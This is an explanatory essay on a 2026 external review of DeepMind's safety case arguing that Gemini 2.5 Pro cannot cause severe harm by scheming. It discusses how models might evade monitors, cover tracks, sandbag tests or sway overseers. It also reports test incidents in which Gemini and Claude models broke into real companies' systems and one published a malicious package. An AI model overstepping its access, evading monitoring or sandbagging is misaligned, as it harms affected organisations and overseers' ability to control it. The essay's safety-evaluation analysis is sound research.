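# Stephen Barrett's 2026 external review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

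## The safety case and how it was reviewed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways have long required them, and AI developers have recently begun to write them. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading language model. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. A year later, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found important gaps, which they think reflect the state of the whole field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

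*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Critics object that safety cases can create false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they are effective.

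The developer normally writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever must decide, such as a board or a regulator. The developer is therefore arguing for a product it has built and wants to use or sell. Even an honest author is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls this a natural concern, since the people writing a safety case are trying to build support for the system. Developers also have a commercial incentive to find the system safe, because a finding of "not safe enough" delays a release. The paper adds that competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but that their reviews are usually infrequent and late.

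### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if it had goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind considered the threat that a model working inside the company might sabotage it by planting flaws in code, spoiling research or steering staff towards bad decisions.

Two abilities carry the argument. Stealth is the ability to act without being noticed by the people and systems that oversee the model. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its setting, along with the ability to use and extend that knowledge. Let H stand for "a misaligned Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm in its deployment", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument that Barrett and colleagues report then runs:

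1. H → (S ∧ A). To cause severe harm, the model would need both abilities.
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A. The model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore ¬H. The model could not cause severe harm.

The inference is valid. H requires both S and A, and Premise 2 is equivalent to ¬(S ∧ A), so H is false if the premises are true. Any dispute must therefore be about the premises.

DeepMind bases premise 1 on expert consensus for awareness and on an analogy with employees for stealth. It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employers, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best humans. The reviewers dispute this premise. For premise 2, DeepMind offers results on proxy tasks, which are tests meant to stand in for an ability that matters in real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks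 and failed the awareness tasks. Each set of results bears on H only if the tasks reflect the ability a schemer would need in practice.

Premise 2 requires only that the model lack stealth or awareness, and DeepMind offers evidence that it lacks both. The extra evidence provides a safety margin only if premise 1 is true. If severe harm required awareness but little stealth, the stealth results would no longer support the conclusion, and the argument would depend on the awareness results alone.

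This is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm, whatever its goals. A developer who argued instead that a model is safe because its goals are good would have to establish what those goals are. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, because a competent schemer would also behave well whenever it suspected that someone was watching. DeepMind avoids this problem by assuming the worst about the model's goals and arguing that they would not matter.

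A model's goals still matter to an inability argument, because the model might deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, and whether it would do so depends on its goals. Buhl and colleagues also expect that inability arguments will not work for systems with far more dangerous abilities. They expect developers of those systems to have to base their case on safeguards, or on the claim that the system will not use those abilities to cause catastrophe.

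The reviewers also had an early doubt about DeepMind's description of its case as an inability argument. A model would need so much stealth because people are overseeing it, and without that oversight the stealth half of premise 1 loses its support. To that extent, the argument is as much about control, meaning the barriers around the model, as about what the model can do. The reviewers listed this among the points they might have developed with more time.

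### The reviewers

Stephen Barrett and four of his co-authors (Francisco Javier Campos Zabala, Sean P. Fillingham, Umair Siddique and James Walpole) belong to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme. Robin Bloomfield is also a member and works at City St George's, University of London. Henry Papadatos is at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The contribution statement credits the idea to Barrett, Papadatos and Ben R. Smith, a Taskforce member who is not an author, and the methodology to Barrett and Bloomfield. Campos Zabala, Fillingham, Siddique and Walpole carried out the investigation. Everyone except Papadatos helped write the paper, and Barrett was lead editor and supervisor.

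The review team had six members. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of about four person-months. This allowed time for a single round of response, with little contact with DeepMind. Between them, the members knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, although some had never worked on a safety case before.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is a preprint on arXiv, dated 23 April 2026. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also lists the paper, but the entry gives no session type. ICML hosts workshops too, so the listing doesn't prove that referees for the main conference accepted the paper.

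### Assurance 2.0

The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Bloomfield devised with the computer scientist John Rushby. Suppose, for example, that a couple claim their smoke alarm will wake them if a fire starts at night. They can set this out in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation that breaks a case into claims, the arguments that link them and the evidence that supports them. The main claim goes at the top, with two subclaims under it, that the alarm sounds when smoke reaches it and that the sound is loud enough to wake them. An argument step explains why these suffice, and it depends on a side claim, that smoke from any room will reach the alarm in time. The evidence, at the bottom, is that one of them pressed the test button last month and the alarm beeped.

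A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. If the button on this alarm tests the battery and the buzzer but not the smoke sensor, the beep gives little support to the first subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this an undercutting defeater. If the couple recall that the alarm stayed silent while the toast burned, they have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence against the claim itself.

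To judge how much a piece of evidence e is worth to a claim c, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it discriminates between c and its negation. One measure they recommend considering comes from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In this example, with invented figures, the beep has a probability of 0.95 if the sensor works and 0.90 if it is dead. The measure is then about 0.03, so the beep is very weak evidence that the sensor works. If the couple hold a smouldering match under the alarm instead, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05, and the measure rises to 0.90.

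The couple may stop once they have dealt with every doubt they could find and no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case indefeasible. Some risk can remain, as long as the couple have consciously accepted it.

Barrett had already used Assurance 2.0 in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They chose it as one of the most developed approaches to measuring confidence, but noted that at most two of the 19 practitioners in a recent study had named it as a way of gaining confidence. The 2026 paper's judgement that Assurance 2.0 served the reviewers well therefore comes from one of the method's inventors and an established user. The objections to DeepMind's case do not depend on that judgement, because a reader can check each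 of them against the argument.

### The procedure

After some background reading, each member of the team read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down their doubts before any discussion, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Together, these notes contained many of the objections developed in later work. How much each member noticed at this stage depended on their experience with AI, evaluations and safety practice.

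Over the next six weeks, the team asked what the top-level claim covered and what decision it might support, and checked the argument against the rules of CAE. Two members each took one branch of the argument, searched it element by element for defeaters, and then criticised each other's findings. Because DeepMind's paper contained no model of the deployed system, the team built one with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its access to tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work.

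They also brainstormed risk pathways, the routes by which a model inside the company could cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail. They used the pathways to test premise 1, since a pathway that needed neither stealth nor awareness would count against it. The pathways also helped them set the standard of proof, because a reviewer should demand more confidence when the pathways are more plausible. They settled on the standard appropriate to a decision to deploy a model, which is stricter than the one for a research paper.

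The reviewers graded the test evidence on a five-point scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They declined to publish numerical probabilities because they thought these would be highly subjective and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. The grades are best read as the opinion of the two members who did the weighing. Those members found that the exercise made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they judged its outputs "not directly useful" and recommended it only if time permits.

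Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases against the use of the evaluations, the reliance on human oversight, and basing a deployment decision only on tests of the product. For Bloomfield and Rushby, a counter-case argues that the top claim is false, which here would mean arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues made the easier argument that DeepMind's case does not justify its conclusion.

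Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this stance from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who wrote *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), to counter the confirmation bias of the people who create a safety case. This counters one bias with another. A reader determined to find fault will find objections efficiently but cannot tell how many would survive a reply, and this review had only one round. The stance is still defensible where the burden of proof lies with the developer.

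### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind's safety case does not define severe harm. In another 2025 DeepMind paper, Rohin Shah and colleagues describe it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". An existential catastrophe plainly counts, but a self-driving car crash does not, because human drivers crash regularly. Shah and colleagues leave society to decide which harms in between are severe, writing that this "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide".

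Barrett and colleagues argue that a developer must state what scale of harm its safety case covers, because otherwise nobody can review it. They hold this even though society has reached no consensus on what losses the public should tolerate, and a company can reasonably disclaim the authority to decide. They therefore built a working definition from two official sources. New York's RAISE Act, as they report it, defines catastrophic harm as death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The United Kingdom's National Protective Security Authority defines severe harm as billions of pounds in economic impact, 101 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers settled on a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

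DeepMind's claim is harder to defend under the reviewers' definition than under its own looser one. At a threshold of $1 billion, one faulty software update can qualify as severe harm, but such an event probably would not "significantly harm humanity" in the sense that Shah and colleagues intended. The reviewers' definition also sets no tolerable probability. Buhl and colleagues, in an illustrative sketch, treat a risk as unacceptable if an event with at least 1,000 deaths has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more. With a threshold of that kind, a reviewer would know how strong the evidence has to be.

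### What the reviewers praised

Despite their criticisms, Barrett and colleagues commend the safety case for its clear top-level claim and the presentation of its argument, call the tests thoughtful, and welcome DeepMind's decision to release them openly. They write that, compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, it is unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on test results and some of its own weak points. Their appendix on logical validity supports this, since they mark ten of the twenty defeaters it lists as ones DeepMind had already identified.

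## Whether severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness

The safety case's top-level claim, which the reviewers praised for its clarity, is broader than the argument supporting it. The claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm by any route, even if misaligned, but the argument covers only severe harm through scheming. The paper's abstract also uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable".

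A misaligned model can do damage without scheming. It might openly pursue a goal it picked up by mistake in training, or many copies of it might fail in the same way at once. According to Barrett and colleagues, the claim, read literally, covers both of these routes to harm as well as misuse by people, but the argument addresses none of them. They understood this breadth to be deliberate. By their account, DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned and whether or not it was scheming. They advise DeepMind either to state in the claim that it covers only scheming or to add arguments about the other routes.

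Much of the dispute over premise 1 depends on whether the broad or the narrow claim is meant, because an accident can refute only the broad one. Evidence against the narrow claim has to concern deliberate, covert action.

### What the tests would have to show

In Assurance 2.0, a "theory" is a self-contained explanation of why an assurance method works. DeepMind cites none, but the reviewers treated premise 1, that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, as an implicit theory and labelled it Theory 1. Whether Theory 1 is right determines what DeepMind has to prove about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

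| What severe harm requires | What would establish safety |
|---|---|
| Both stealth and awareness | The model lacks at least one |
| Either stealth or awareness | The model lacks both |
| Awareness only | The model lacks awareness |
| Neither | No result on these tests |

DeepMind's argument assumes that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers think either ability might be enough. They argue that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if someone has put the information it needs into its context window, the text available to it as it works. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or might work in plain view because the people around it approve of what it is doing. The reviewers therefore ask DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities.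 The guidance for CAE also discourages either-or arguments, because a reader often needs both halves to be confident enough in the whole. DeepMind already has results on both abilities, so the change might require little new testing, but each set of results would have to be convincing by itself.

Some of these examples do not count against Theory 1. A model that reads facts about its deployment in its prompt and acts on them already has some situational awareness. Tests of the bare model could miss this awareness, which is a problem for premise 2 but not for premise 1. Similarly, a model that persuades staff to stop watching it, without their realising why, is using something very like stealth. The example in which people approve of the harmful work is a better counterexample, because the model then has nothing to hide.

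DeepMind set a low threshold for situational awareness and a very high one for stealth, which makes the stealth requirement more open to challenge. If severe harm takes more than basic awareness, it still takes basic awareness, so premise 1 still holds. But if severe harm takes less stealth than the best humans have, the premise is false, and a model could fall well short of the best humans and still be stealthy enough to cause severe harm.

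Barrett and colleagues argue that deployment could reduce how much stealth and situational awareness a model needs to cause severe harm. Prompts and stored memory may give the model information it would otherwise have to work out, and a series of actions that each look harmless may escape notice even if the model has little skill at stealth. They mistakenly write that DeepMind requires "top-human level" for both abilities, when the safety case requires only basic situational awareness.

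### Two accidents and a rogue trader

DeepMind supports the stealth half of premise 1 by claiming that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers looked for cases where humans had caused severe harm while subject to such oversight.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Barrett and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, citing an article whose title gives the possible cost as "up to £2.3bn". If that estimate is roughly right, the outage passes their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The reviewers, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, report losses of more than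 $460 million, which is less than half their threshold, so the incident does not count as severe harm under their definition.

Both events were accidents. The CrowdStrike outage contradicts the wording of DeepMind's sentence about humans, and it counts against the broad top-level claim, which applies whatever the reason for the damage. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody was trying to get a harmful change past colleagues who would have stopped it.

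The reviewers could reply that a saboteur might submit the same change on purpose. Colleagues who missed it as a mistake might well miss it as sabotage, and the saboteur would need to stay hidden only until the change went live. This reply is good but limited, because a saboteur has to know which flaw will both pass review and do enormous damage, and the engineers at CrowdStrike did not. The accidents make it doubtful that sabotage requires the stealth of the best humans, but we can't infer from them how much it does require.

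The reviewers also cite the French bank Société Générale, without giving a loss or describing what happened. They group it with CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as a case of accepted changes or failed oversight, in which nobody needed top-human covert behaviour. It fits awkwardly in that group because it involved deliberate concealment. By the widely reported account, the trader at the centre of the 2008 affair, Jérôme Kerviel, hid huge unauthorised positions behind fictitious trades and cost the bank billions of euros. He had to deceive the people overseeing him, which is consistent with DeepMind's premise, but it is less clear that he had to be among the best in the world at it. If a fairly ordinary trader could conceal that much, the case supports a requirement of some stealth but undermines the requirement of top human-level stealth.

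### The literature on awareness

DeepMind claims expert consensus for the situational awareness half of premise 1 and cites two works. One, a 2022 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that develops misaligned goals in training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about how they train and deploy it. Such a model needs some situational awareness, but on the reviewers' reading, Cotra does not establish how much it needs or how to measure it.

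The other, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, treats situational awareness as a key enabler of the same kind of deception. According to Barrett and colleagues, it also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. DeepMind cites the paper for the first point and omits the second. The omission damages the broad claim but has little effect on the narrow one, because reward hacking need not involve scheming.

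DeepMind cites three further papers on what level and type of awareness severe harm requires. Two, by Berglund and colleagues and by Laine and colleagues, mainly measure awareness and find that it appears to increase with model size, but they do not identify a level at which it becomes dangerous. The third, an earlier paper by Phuong and colleagues, connects a model's knowledge of itself to its ability to act on that knowledge. The reviewers consider it the most relevant of the three, but still only partial support.

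The reviewers conclude that these sources support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. This seems too harsh for the claim about scheming. They accept that Cotra's report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness. Premise 1 requires only a minimum level of awareness, so the remaining gap matters only if a model could cause severe harm by scheming with less than "basic" awareness. That is hard to judge because DeepMind does not define "basic" precisely.

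### Oversight of staff and oversight of models

DeepMind's stealth threshold comes from its analogy with employees, and the reviewers wrote one of their three counter-cases against it. DeepMind labels the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the paper, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

They point out that a good record of preventing harm by insiders is not enough. For the analogy to hold, companies must also watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch staff, and the agents must resemble staff in the ways that matter to oversight.

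The published case does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve or block an action, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down, so readers cannot tell how closely DeepMind will watch it. The reviewers expect oversight to be weaker in practice than DeepMind assumes. Checking takes time, a model can produce more than people can read, and staff tend to check less once they have seen it do good work. People who monitor automated systems also come to over-trust them, tire of frequent alerts and hurry under pressure. A model may also influence their judgement, as happened in one of DeepMind's tests.

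Models also differ from employees. They act faster, and many copies can have the same fault because they share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model might be so good at some narrow task, such as coding, that no reviewer could follow its work, and then it would need little stealth. DeepMind had already listed many of these differences as defeaters. The disagreement is over whether it could rely on the analogy without resolving them. It could not in a case meant to justify deployment, because the threshold of top human-level stealth has no other support.

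The reviewers suggest that DeepMind either lower that threshold or strengthen its claim about the oversight of AI agents. They also suggest limiting the case to an environment with specified oversight mechanisms. Specifying the mechanisms seems like the better fix, because how much stealth a model needs depends on who and what monitors it.

The counterargument leaves out some differences that favour the overseers. A company can record everything a model does in a test and search the records later. It can also replay a decision with one fact changed, which no employer can do with an employee. Barrett and colleagues also give no measurements of how often reviewers at an AI company miss harmful work. Without such measurements, they can show that DeepMind's premise is unproven, but not that it is false.

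### Routes to severe harm

The reviewers divide risk pathways into two classes. In one, which they call precursor pathways, a model already in use weakens the company's safeguards, and a more capable successor later exploits the weakness. A misaligned model might weaken the safeguards deliberately through its routine work on the systems that test and monitor models. Safeguards could also weaken with an aligned model if staff gradually handed over so much work that they no longer understood their own systems well enough to notice a fault.

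In the other class, the model causes severe harm directly. It might act on goals of its own, or an employee might create the danger by mistake, for example by giving it more access than its task requires or by failing to isolate a test environment. The team rated deliberate weakening of safeguards as low to moderate in plausibility, but rising. They considered gradual over-reliance highly plausible without robust oversight, and staff error moderately plausible without further defences. These ratings are the team's judgements and are not based on incident data or probabilities.

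The reviewers think that a model would probably need situational awareness to deliberately weaken safeguards, but that it generally would not need stealth, because people could not reliably check the volume of work it produces. This is a reason to doubt that the model would need exceptional skill at concealment, but the pathway still depends on people failing to notice the harmful changes.

Over-reliance and staff error are more serious problems for Theory 1. Over-reliance strictly requires only agency, the capacity to act autonomously. For staff error, the reviewers list stealth and awareness as helpful but not necessary. Both pathways belong in the bottom row of the table, because the danger would remain even if DeepMind showed, as the reviewers recommend, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth and awareness. To rule out these pathways, DeepMind would need evidence about permissions, isolation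 and review. It could also narrow its claim to scheming, since neither pathway requires a model that schemes.

### The 2026 test incidents

In the months after the review appeared, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The review therefore does not compare these incidents with the staff-error pathway, but they closely resemble one of its examples of that pathway, in which an agent reaches real systems from a badly isolated test environment.

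Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, was running a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment had unintended internet access. Gemini guessed passwords to get into one system and used login details it found in a public repository to get into the other two.

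Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Google also said the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* notes that Google did not disclose which version of Gemini was involved, so the incidents cannot be tied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

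Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar events involving Claude models, again in tests with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

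None of this is severe harm as Barrett and colleagues define it. The companies report no casualties and no losses approaching $1 billion. They had instructed the models to attack a target, and Anthropic was running its models without the cyber safeguards it normally releases them with. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use inside a company.

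These incidents do show that a model can go undetected without trying to hide. Irregular told Google about the May break-ins only in late July. Anthropic found its first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached had not detected the activity. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, and reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. This fits the reviewers' argument that weak oversight can reduce the stealth a model needs.

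The evidence on awareness is less clear. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to Claude's mistaken belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. If so, better situational awareness might have prevented harm, whereas DeepMind's argument treats a lack of awareness as protection. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with altered evidence, the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

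Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and classifies both as misalignment. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. By Anthropic's account, then, the Claude models were misaligned and caused harm without scheming. DeepMind's top-level claim covers this kind of case, but its argument does not.

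## How much the test results show

DeepMind uses sixteen tests to support premise 2, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers largely accept that the model did badly on them, but doubt that this shows much about what it could do when working inside Google, where it would have memory, tools and colleagues who give it information.

### The sixteen tests

Five tests concern stealth. In the first, the model can do something subversive and must then hide the traces. The second measures whether it can word prohibited content so that an automated monitor misses it. The third is a long strategic task that involves breaking rules, and the fourth concerns patterns in how the model is overseen. In the fifth, the model tries to steer a person's decision without the person noticing. DeepMind compared the model's scores with those of people, but it had few human results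 and warned readers to take them "with a pinch of salt".

The other eleven tests concern situational awareness. In most of them, the model works as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to its own settings and sometimes its own code. In nine, it has to realise that those settings are obstructing its task. The other two involve a broken tool and information in logs. The reviewers found no argument that the eleven tests cover all three parts of situational awareness: having the relevant knowledge, using it and extending it.

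### Weighing a failed test

As in the smoke alarm example, the reviewers compared how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The likelihood ratio puts this comparison in one number:

P(e | c) / P(e | ¬c)

To update on a piece of evidence, you multiply your odds on the claim by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a higher ratio supports the claim, and a lower one counts against it. The ratio is about 1.06 for the beep from the test button and 19 for the smouldering match.

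Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend measures of this kind because a claim can be probable for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, someone who always thought Gemini 2.5 Pro too clumsy to deceive anyone will still think so after the tests, but their confidence does not come from the results.

The two team members who weighed the evidence reported grades instead of ratios: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They left out numbers partly because of the subjectivity and overlap already mentioned, and partly because a precise ratio would not settle the main dispute, which is over whether the tests measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to real use. Past work on numerical methods also supports their caution. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and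 Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases and found that every one could give implausible results.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

For both abilities, the evidence gives moderate support to a claim about the tests and weak support to the claim DeepMind needs, which is that the model lacks the ability. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War. American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found the fewest per square foot on the engines. The engines needed the most armour, not the least, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. The count was accurate,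 but it covered only damage that a plane could survive. DeepMind's scores may likewise be accurate without showing that the model lacks an ability, and Barrett and colleagues complain that the safety case attaches the scores to its claims without an argument connecting them.

In their 2025 paper on cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues expected such comparative judgements to add useful information before a deployment decision, even without an absolute probability. The 2026 review gives little support for this, since the members who did the weighing found little use for its outputs. The reasons they gave for each grade are more informative than the grades.

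### Eleven awareness tests or three

Nine of the eleven awareness tests share one pattern, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each failed test has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of the claim that the model lacks situational awareness, and that a reader starts with even odds. If all eleven tests are independent, the ratios multiply:

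1.9¹¹ ≈ 1,165, which gives a probability of 99.9%.

If there are really only three independent tests:

1.9³ ≈ 6.9, which gives a probability of 87%.

The second calculation leaves about 150 times as much doubt. Starting at even odds also favors DeepMind, because the developer bears the burden of proof. A reader who starts at four to one against the claim reaches 99.7% confidence with eleven independent tests but only 63% with three.

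Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general rule for a second piece of evidence, e₂, that follows a first, e₁:

P(c | e₂ ∧ e₁) / P(c | e₁) = P(e₂ | c ∧ e₁) / P(e₂ | e₁)

The left side is the factor by which e₂ raises the probability of the claim. The numerator on the right cannot exceed 1, so e₂ adds little if e₁ already made e₂ likely. If a model that has failed one test about its settings has a 95% chance of failing another, the second failure can raise the probability that the model lacks awareness by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

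Counting nine similar tests as one is a little too strict, because nine failures are less likely than one to be the result of bad luck or an oddity in a single task. In the invented example, the right answer is probably between 87% and 99.9%, but 87% is the better starting point, and a reader who saw only the number eleven would start from 99.9%.

A model could also understand its situation and still fail an individual test because it gives up early or handles tools badly. The more often that happens, the closer the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The reviewers think the failures are only slightly more likely if the model lacks basic situational awareness in real use than if it has it.

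### Which stealth tests carry weight

According to the reviewers, only the tests of covering tracks and evading a monitor meaningfully support DeepMind's claim. Covering tracks requires several covert skills in sequence, from spotting an opportunity to escaping later detection, and evading a monitor requires the model to get past a system that is actively looking for it. A model with the stealth of the best humans should have done better on both. The long strategic task provides less support, because a stealthy model could still fail it by planning poorly.

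The review is inconsistent about the other two tests, which concern oversight patterns and human decisions. Its appendix on weighing the evidence treats them as weak evidence for the claim, because persuasion, speed or hurried users might explain the results just as well. Its counter-case on evaluations calls them weak evidence *against* the claim. The first description implies a likelihood ratio near 1, and the second a ratio below 1. DeepMind's case is weaker if the second is right, but the review does not explain the difference.

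The test on human decisions produced the most worrying figure. According to the review, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers use this result mainly to challenge DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, and it supports that challenge well, because overseers whom the model can sway are a poor safeguard. The result is harder to use as a measure of stealth, because the reviewers say the test measures persuasion more than concealment, and they do not report how often a highly skilled person would have succeeded.

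DeepMind's high threshold for stealth makes its case easier to support, provided the threshold is right. DeepMind only has to show that the model is less stealthy than the best humans, and clumsy attempts at a cover-up are decent evidence of that.

### Why a model might fail a test it could pass

Barrett's review gives six arguments against DeepMind's use of the evaluation results, any one of which would undermine that use if strong enough. One is that the awareness tests are narrow, and another is that there are few informative stealth tests. A third, that the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), is potentially more damaging than either, because DeepMind could not overcome it by adding tests of the same kind.

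Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model with both abilities has a 0.2 probability of deliberately failing every test. A full set of failures then has a probability of at least 0.2 even if DeepMind's claim is false, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5. A reader who starts at even odds could not become more than 83% confident in the claim, however many tests the model failed.

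DeepMind lists sandbagging among the limitations of its case, but the reviewers found no technique to prevent it and no estimate of how it would affect the conclusion. They offer no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged, but their objection doesn't require any, because DeepMind's argument already assumes the worst about the model's goals.

DeepMind could reply that sandbagging itself requires situational awareness, since the model must recognise the test and see what it would gain by failing. This would answer the sandbagging objection to the stealth results if DeepMind had other proof that the model lacked awareness. It cannot answer the objection to the awareness results, because a model aware enough to sandbag would fail the same tests as a model with no awareness.

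Models form beliefs about whether they are being tested, and those beliefs can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, mistook a real company for part of an exercise. This is not evidence of sandbagging. If anything, a model that cannot tell a test from real work will find it hard to underperform only on tests. But the incident makes it unsafe to assume that a model takes each task at face value.

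A model may also fail without intending to deceive. It might detect that its settings block the task but leave them alone because nobody has authorised it to change them. DeepMind's tests record whether the model acts, so they cannot distinguish this model from one that did not detect the problem. The reviewers point out that DeepMind neither examined the model's internal workings nor used techniques designed to draw out hidden abilities.

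### Capability and propensity

In their initial notes, the reviewers remarked that the case concentrates on the model's capability for scheming and not on its propensity, meaning how inclined it is to scheme, but they did not develop the point. The objection is weak by itself, because an inability argument is meant to hold whatever the model is inclined to do. Propensity matters if the model is partly able to scheme and can sometimes succeed. The reviewers also objected in these notes that DeepMind treats capability as all or nothing.

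The possibility of an aware but obedient model suggests a better version of the objection, which is that DeepMind's awareness tests already partly measure propensity. A model that can act but is disinclined to gets the same score as one that can't.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The article's main example is a test in which Anthropic's researchers closed off a model's harmless options one by one until it resorted to blackmail. Such a test can show what a model is capable of under pressure, but critics thought the public took it as evidence of what models normally do. DeepMind's tests carry the opposite risk, that a reader will mistake a model's reluctance for inability.

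The institute's researchers are now trying to separate what models can do from what they tend to do, by stating hypotheses in advance and designing experiments to test them. DeepMind could do the same by repeating each awareness test after telling the model about the obstacle and giving it permission to remove it. If the model still failed, it would probably lack some practical skill, and its original failure would be weak evidence about its awareness. If it succeeded, DeepMind would know that the model had originally either not noticed the obstacle or not been willing to remove it, and could find out which by varying only the permission.

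### The model alone and the model at work

The reviewers divide the deployed system into eleven components and say that DeepMind's tests cover one, the language model. This slightly overstates the gap, since the tests also give the model a computer and files. But most of the awareness tests last a single session, and a model with stored memory could learn about its situation gradually from prompts, documents and the results of earlier work. The reviewers recommend testing the whole agent over several sessions or narrowing the claim to what DeepMind tested. Either would be fairly straightforward, which makes this one of their most practical criticisms.

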